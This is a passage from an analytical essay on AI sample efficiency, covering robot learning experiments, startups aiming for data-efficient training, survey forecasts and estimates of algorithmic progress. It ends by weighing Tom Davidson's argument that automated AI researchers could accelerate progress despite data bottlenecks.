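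Companies that only want a robot to walk can avoid most of this practice by using a simulator. In 2021, Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to walk on uneven ground in about 20 minutes by running thousands of simulated copies in parallel on one graphics card, then transferred what it had learned to a real robot. Training took the same time as in *A Walk in the Park* but used far more samples, which hardly mattered because they were simulated. Developers therefore have less incentive to improve real-world sample efficiency on tasks they can simulate well.

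Tasks that involve friction, flexible materials or tight fits are harder to simulate, which makes learning on the robot itself more attractive. In January 2024, Jianlan Luo and colleagues introduced SERL, software with which a robot arm took 25 to 50 minutes on average to learn tasks such as inserting a circuit board and routing a cable. Later that year, Luo and colleagues presented HIL-SERL. After 1 to 2.5 hours of practice, it reached near-perfect success on harder tasks, including assembling parts of a computer and a shelf, and fitting a timing belt that bends as the robot handles it.

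The later tasks were harder, so the longer time doesn't mean that sample efficiency got worse between January and October. The hours also aren't comparable to those for learning to walk. HIL-SERL's robots started with human demonstrations and a vision network trained on other images, and a person took over when they were about to fail. Robot hours don't include the vision training or measure how much each human correction helped.

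Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, relied even more on earlier training for its π*0.6 model in November 2025. It trained the model on demonstrations from many robots and tasks, then improved it with human corrections and the model's own attempts. On some of the hardest tasks, learning from experience more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The company showed the model making espresso drinks, folding laundry and assembling boxes. Such gains could make a robot commercially useful. But the model had already learned from demonstrations before it began practicing, so its practice time can't be compared with the 20 minutes an A1 needed to learn from scratch.

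Robot learning has therefore become more practical through better tuning, more pre-training and more human help, while researchers have chosen harder tasks. None of these experiments isolates the contribution of better algorithms. To do that, researchers would have to keep the task, robot, demonstrations and pre-trained model the same and change only the learning method. On present evidence, forecasters can't tell whether sample efficiency on real robots has been doubling faster since 2022 than before.

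Commercial use has begun on a small scale. In 2022, Jerry Luo and colleagues described using RL to control the cooling systems of two commercial facilities, where it cut energy use by about 9% and 13% in live tests. The system had to learn partly from existing records because trying bad settings could overheat a building. In November 2025, AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, announced that it was using real-world RL on a pilot production line with the electronics manufacturer Longcheer. The company said its robots could learn new skills in tens of minutes instead of weeks, but there is no common task on which to compare that time with earlier methods.

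If learning times like these hold up in factories, robot practice may already be cheap enough for many tasks. HIL-SERL needed at most 2.5 hours, which would cost $150 at $60 an hour for the robot and a supervisor. Halving that time would save $75 per task, but an engineer's time to set up the robot or define success could easily cost as much. A manufacturer would probably pay more to halve the robot's failure rate than to halve its practice time. The commercial reward for sample efficiency should be larger for long, varied jobs that robots can't yet learn in a few hours, and for companies that must teach many robots many different tasks.

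### Laboratories founded to need less data

Investors have begun to directly fund research on data efficiency. Flapping Airplanes, founded in San Francisco in late 2025 by Smith and the brothers Ben and Asher Spector, raised $180 million in January 2026. Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026) gives the company's valuation as $1.5 billion and names Google Ventures, Sequoia Capital, Index Ventures and Menlo Ventures as investors. According to TBPN Digest, the company was two months old and had 11 employees when it raised the money.

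Flapping Airplanes raised another $1 billion in October at a valuation of $6 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its total funding of nearly $1.2 billion is slightly more than Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending on RL environments in a single year.

The company's founders estimate that people are 100,000 to a million times as data-efficient as current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. The founders are considering new training objectives and possibly a replacement for gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters a little at a time to reduce its errors. A millionfold gain would be about 20 doublings. The estimate indicates how large a gain the founders are aiming for, but not how much of it is achievable.

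The expected customers are companies with little data of their own. Asher Spector describes businesses whose AI suppliers tell them they need more training data, and whose own teams are disappointed with the results. TBPN Digest names robotics, scientific discovery and trading as areas of demand. Smith argues that a millionfold gain in data efficiency would make it a million times easier to adapt AI to a particular business. That probably overstates the benefit, because a company would still have to connect the model to its systems and check its work. But the example answers part of Patel's argument, since a business with a unique task can't spread its training costs over billions of sessions.

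Flapping Airplanes has nevertheless put off serving such customers. Smith told the interviewer that revenue would force the company to focus on customer requests at the expense of basic research. Stanciuc reported that in October the company still had nothing on sale, though it planned to sell its technology eventually. The example complicates the idea that commercial use speeds up research, because Smith thinks customers would slow the research down, at least at this stage, even though expected profits attracted the money for it.

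The investors' explanation is close to Hicks's. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* argues that developers have run out of internet text and that data, not computation, are now the bottleneck. Sequoia has invested in Flapping Airplanes, so it has an interest in this view. By October, Asher Spector expected demand for AI to outpace the supply of both chips and data. Although the company was founded to save data, it also had a strong reason to save computation. It was writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's graphics chips, and Stanciuc quotes Spector as saying that 10% more performance from each chip would be "tremendously economically valuable".

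The other well-known example is Core Automation, founded by Jerry Tworek, who left OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that early that year he was seeking $500 million to $1 billion for research on models that would need 100 times less data and learn continuously from experience. The hundredfold saving is still a target. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* describes plans to develop learning algorithms that go beyond pre-training and RL, and to automate the company's own research first.

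Tworek said that this kind of fundamental research was no longer a priority at OpenAI. Rzeczpospolita's *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium. Miliard dolarów na start* (2026) adds, citing Wired, that he had struggled to get resources for his projects and disagreed with OpenAI's chief scientist about research direction. As a founder raising money, Tworek has reasons to present his former employer as neglecting his idea. But if the account is right, commercial success with existing methods had drawn resources away from more radical work on data efficiency, and outside investors then offered to fund that work.

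Neither company's funding is evidence that sample efficiency has improved. Flapping Airplanes promised in January to publish some of its research soon, but it does not appear to have reported a measured gain in data efficiency by October. The lack of a reported gain doesn't show whether the research has succeeded, because a laboratory might keep a valuable method secret.

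## Forecasts that depend on sample efficiency

In 2016, 33 machine-learning researchers estimated when a program would outperform human novices on half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play, without any knowledge specific to the game. Their combined answer gave even odds of this happening within 6.6 years, or by about the end of 2022. The question was one of 32 milestones in a survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

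Nobody seems to have settled whether the forecast came true. The survey didn't specify how well a novice plays, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a later survey, repeated the question without defining a novice. Twenty minutes of play is 72,000 frames or 18,000 agent steps, less than a fifth of the Atari 100k budget. In 2021, EfficientZero beat the professional tester on 14 of 26 games, but after 111 minutes of play. If its scores rose in proportion to playing time, its median after 20 minutes was about 20% of the tester's level. That might beat a novice who had just picked up the controller, but not one who plays half as well as the tester. The 26 games also leave out the hardest Atari games.

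Dorner's trend gives dates for a similar task. DQN's median score was 79% of the tester's, and reaching it in 20 minutes instead of with 200 million frames takes

log2(200,000,000 / 72,000) ≈ 11.4 doublings

of sample efficiency. Counting from February 2015, Dorner's four estimates of the doubling time for this score, 8.2 to 12.2 months, put the date between December 2022 and October 2026. EfficientZero was at most 2.5 doublings short in 2021, but progress at human-level scores has been so slow since then that even the later date looks too early.

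Respondents to the same survey expected a program to need 8.8 years to beat professional testers on all Atari games, with no limit on practice. Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 games of the standard set after four years, using up to 90 billion frames per game. Researchers were too pessimistic about final performance and may have been too optimistic about sample efficiency, so a forecaster can't infer one from the other.

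Respondents also forecast when a program would beat the best Go players after practising on only as many games as those players had. According to the survey, DeepMind's AlphaGo had practised on about 100 million games and the champion Lee Sedol on about 50,000, a 2,000-fold difference, or 11 doublings. The median forecast of 17.6 years therefore implies a doubling time of about 19 months, compared with about 8 months for the Atari forecast. Different respondents answered the two questions, and beating champions is harder than beating novices. Still, the experts expected large gains in both Go and Atari without assuming a common rate.

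### Less computation can mean more data

For language models, forecasters usually rely on estimates of "algorithmic progress", most of which measure compute efficiency. *Algorithmic progress in language models* analysed 231 models and found that the computation needed to reach a fixed performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is not a doubling time for sample efficiency, because a method can save computation by using more data.

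The Chinchilla scaling law led to exactly this kind of saving. Following earlier advice, developers had trained very large models on relatively little text. Google's PaLM, for example, used about 1.44 tokens per parameter, whereas the Chinchilla law recommends about 20. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the new balance cuts the computation needed for a given loss about fourfold at PaLM's scale. Training computation grows with parameters times tokens, so the number of tokens is proportional to the square root of computation times tokens per parameter. It therefore changes by a factor of

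√(20 / (4 × 1.44)) ≈ 1.9

Compute efficiency quadrupled while sample efficiency fell by almost half. By contrast, Kim and colleagues' ensembles needed less data but far more computation.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* also tried to separate the two. Its model assumes that better methods make each token, and each parameter, worth more every year. The doubling time for data efficiency is then

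T_D = (β_data / β_year) × ln 2

where β_data describes how strongly the loss responds to more data, and β_year how much the part of the loss due to limited data falls each year. With the paper's central estimates of 0.040 and 0.036, T_D is about 9 months.

This is the closest thing to a published doubling time for language-model sample efficiency, but it's too uncertain to use. The 95% interval for β_year runs from −0.002 to 0.080. At zero, data efficiency never doubles, and at 0.080 it doubles about every four months if β_data stays the same. The fit can attribute progress to better use of either data or parameters, and only the estimate of their combined effect on computation is reasonably stable. Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, notes in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shift most of the gain to parameters instead.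 Even a precise estimate would not separate better training text from better learning from the same text.

### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

*Algorithmic progress in language models* extrapolated its estimates to a 22,000-fold compute saving between 2014 and 2023, though the savings it observed in its data were below 10,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment, though they date it to 2012–2023.

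They started with a small Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the network encodes word order, measuring how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, which is higher because some improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for better datasets, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parameters for each token raises the total to about 76.

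Much of the remaining gain seems to depend on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, the Transformer's reduction in compute relative to the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolate this to 352-fold at 2023 computing budgets. Multiplying by 3.7 for the Chinchilla rebalancing and 2.6 for improvements that don't depend on scale gives about 3,360-fold. The Transformer and the rebalancing, which both depend on scale, account for 88% of this total in logarithmic terms.

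The estimate falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, a gap that could come from data selection, many small innovations or errors in the fitted curves. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the estimate extrapolates the LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude of computation to reach 2023 budgets. A modest error in the LSTM's slope would change the 352-fold figure considerably. Still, the experiments are strong evidence against a 22,000-fold gain at small scale, and they cast doubt on whether developers could keep improving at the old rate without increasing computation.

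Because of this dependence on scale, measured efficiency can rise even when developers invent nothing new. Suppose they use the same Transformer design every year, with a fixed twofold improvement over the plain version, and only increase the computation. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the design's compute efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, doubling every 17 months. Its advantage over the plain Transformer would stay twofold. Sample efficiency could show the same effect if a new recipe has a better data exponent than an old one, because its advantage would grow with the size of the training set. The doubling time would then depend on which old recipe the forecaster uses for comparison.

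### How fast language models have improved

Ho's best guess, in the same Epoch AI newsletter, is that software improvements cut the computation needed for a given capability tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. This guess includes training after the main pre-training phase, for which little public data exists. A tenfold rate implies a million-fold gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which the differences between the two models' designs don't easily explain. Ho thinks that better data and scale-dependent improvements both matter, but isn't sure that they account for the whole gain. Scale alone doesn't explain the past year's progress well, because models improved without much growth in training computation.

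Steven Byrnes argues that the rate is much slower in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026). He estimates that, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the compute efficiency of learning algorithms has improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes much of the remaining progress to better data and to engineering for particular chips. Gains from such engineering are limited because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity.

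Byrnes checks his view against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. The cost therefore halved every nine months, which is close to the usual estimate of algorithmic progress. Byrnes suggests that hardware contributed a factor of 6, learning algorithms 5, engineering 2.5 and data 8. If so, learning algorithms doubled compute efficiency only about every three years. He proposed these factors to see whether his account could explain the total, so the fact that they multiply to 600 shows only that his account is possible. Byrnes also says he has no experience training language models.

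The experiment in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) gives better evidence on data. Patel and J. Han trained small models with combinations of publicly known recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest computing budget, better text reduced the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes 3.7-fold. Newer text helped by about the same amount whichever recipe they used. The combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, well below the threefold yearly estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

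If parameters and tokens shrank in equal proportion in the experiment, the number of tokens fell by a factor equal to the square root of the saving in computation. Sample efficiency would then have doubled about every three years, or every six years counting only better recipes. This is a rough estimate because it assumes how the saving was divided, and because the small models could not benefit fully from changes designed for large ones. The recipes were also not designed to save text, and retuning Rainbow showed that sample efficiency can rise quickly when researchers try to raise it.

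These estimates don't give a reliable doubling time for the sample efficiency of language models. One statistical fit suggests nine months but is also consistent with no progress at all, and a small experiment suggests a doubling time of years. Forecasters therefore have to assume a rate or find an argument that doesn't depend on one.

### Letting automated researchers find the method

Tom Davidson makes an argument of the latter kind in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He imagines AI systems taking over AI research and improving their own software faster and faster, with little growth in the number of chips. Sceptics object that current models need so many examples that collecting data for every job would take years or decades. Davidson replies that automated researchers would first invent a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as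 people. A thousand workers in each occupation could then record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would supply more than 300 years of experience per occupation. He expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within a year.

He thinks automated researchers would succeed partly because they would have strong incentives to learn from fewer samples. Companies today have mixed incentives, since many can buy data or collect it from customers. But a system that was already very good at AI research and had not yet learned most other jobs would gain enormously from learning them quickly. These incentives can explain why researchers would look for a method, but not how long they would take to find it.

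Davidson's second reason is that the existence of people proves that human-level sample efficiency is possible. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Erdil tried to turn this kind of proof into a probability. He argues that, with the right algorithm, a brain-like amount of computation and a lifetime of data are enough for human abilities. He also argues that developers already have the computation and, for most tasks, the data. He assumes that finding the algorithm takes at most 10^45 operations, an upper limit on the useful computation evolution could have performed. Developers have so far used perhaps 10^26 to 10^30.

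Erdil spreads the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude in between. A thousandfold increase in cumulative computation by 2030 would cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives a chance of about 16% to 20%. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but says the true chance should be higher because developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more computation. The calculation doesn't need a past trend, but its answer depends on the even spread. A forecaster who thought the algorithm was likely to be near the upper end of the range would get a far lower probability from the same existence proof.

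The third reason is that learning algorithms transfer between domains better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned both games with the same algorithm. The Transformer began as a tool for language and now also handles images and sound. Human learning evolved long before physics or accounting existed, yet people can learn both.

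These examples show that an algorithm can work in a new domain, but AlphaZero and the Transformer are weaker evidence that it will need few samples there. AlphaZero played itself millions of times in each game, which is only possible with a perfect simulator. Data savings also don't always transfer, since high weight decay saved Kim and colleagues a lot of data on web text but not on mathematics. People are a better example of learning a new domain from few samples, though they also draw on childhood experience. Davidson proposes developing methods on some digital tasks, testing them on very different ones, and improving those that transfer. That would reduce the risk that methods fail in new domains, at least for tasks with quick and reliable tests.

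He lists four ways to reach human-level sample efficiency: better training from scratch, in-context learning, synthetic data, and an entirely new approach. He is unsure about the first because it is unclear how much language-model training has improved. His conclusion requires only one of the four to work, which is more likely than any particular one working. The missing doubling time therefore doesn't refute his conclusion, but without it he has no measured rate from which to predict a date.

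### Three ways the acceleration could fail

The argument is easier to accept if AI research has already become very fast. Davidson thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because far less data demonstrates good research judgement than teaches programming. Once automated research has begun, he expects data problems to slow it but not to stop it from accelerating.

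One such problem is that developers have mostly improved data by extracting what people already know, such as by filtering web pages or paying experts. To teach a model to surpass experts, they need examples better than any expert can provide. Models could produce these by thinking longer or solving problems whose answers a program can check, but Davidson expects this to be harder than collecting human work.

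New techniques create a similar problem. Today's models learned how the Transformer works partly from the millions of explanations and programs people have written about it or with it. An automated researcher that invented a replacement would have to write its own training material, and models often learn less from text written by other models. Davidson calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax". A system with low sample efficiency would face it while searching for more efficient ways to learn.

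Davidson argues that such a handicap makes each step longer but doesn't stop progress from accelerating. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates. But if the handicap is a factor of 2 at the first step, 4 at the second and 8 at the third, each step takes 24 months and progress doesn't accelerate. Davidson's conclusion therefore requires the handicap to stay roughly constant, and nobody has measured it above human level. He points out that data in some fields is already close to expert quality. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the handicap may be small.

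A shortage of computation could also stop the acceleration. Forecasters often describe the returns to software research by a number r, where each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies compute efficiency by 2^r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. If r is 1.4 when training computation is growing, but progress would be half as fast without that growth, the relevant r is 0.7 and the acceleration fades. Davidson accepts that scale-dependent improvements could very plausibly prevent an explosion this way, but classifies this as a shortage of computation, not data.

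The classification is reasonable, but it leaves a gap in his reply to people who worry about data. He describes software progress as getting the same capabilities from less computation and less data. Most of the estimates he extrapolates measure only the reduction in computation. The Chinchilla rebalancing reduced computation by using more data, so a forecast of progress with a fixed stock of text has to exclude gains of that kind.

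### Whether better learning is the right target

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025), Beren Millidge attributes most past algorithmic progress to data, and Patel and Han's experiment partly supports him. He adds that true algorithmic progress seemed to be contributing more by 2025, through new network designs and a new optimizer. He thinks the recent success of RL also owes a lot to data, because better pre-training made language models succeed often enough to learn from rewards.

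Forecasters disagree about what would happen if data produced most of the gains and the existing stock ran low. Patel and Han warn that developers can filter a fixed body of text only so many times, but they didn't test whether synthetic text can replace new text. They also cite Ryan Greenblatt's reply that automated researchers could run many small experiments to find better training data. Training data might then improve faster, even if learning algorithms didn't improve. Davidson could then be right that AI research accelerates, but for a reason other than better sample efficiency.

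Byrnes instead expects a new kind of AI that needs little computation to learn and does not get its abilities from training data. He suspects that researchers quickly get close to the best an existing approach can do, so large gains come from new ones. If he is right, rates measured on language models cannot be used to predict when the change will come. Davidson's fourth route allows for such a change, but he expects researchers to have several workable routes without it.

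Nathan Lambert, a language-model researcher, doubts that AI has to learn as people do. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (August 2025), he replied to Patel's view that models are held back because they don't keep learning on the job. Lambert argued that developers can keep scaling current systems and give them better access to relevant context, and that the result will look much like human learning from the outside. Continual learning is a narrower topic than sample efficiency, but the same reasoning suggests that a forecaster should ask whether a system can do the job rather than how many examples it took to train.

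The disagreement between Lambert and Patel depends largely on how much of a job fits in a model's context. A programmer's task often comes with code, documentation and tests, so a model may need no further training. A repair technician may rely on sounds, touch and habits that nobody has written down. If a model can do such a job after reading a few days of records, its inefficient training hardly matters to the employer. But if it needs thousands of recorded repairs for each type of machine, when the job is automated depends on how quickly somebody collects them or finds a method that needs fewer.
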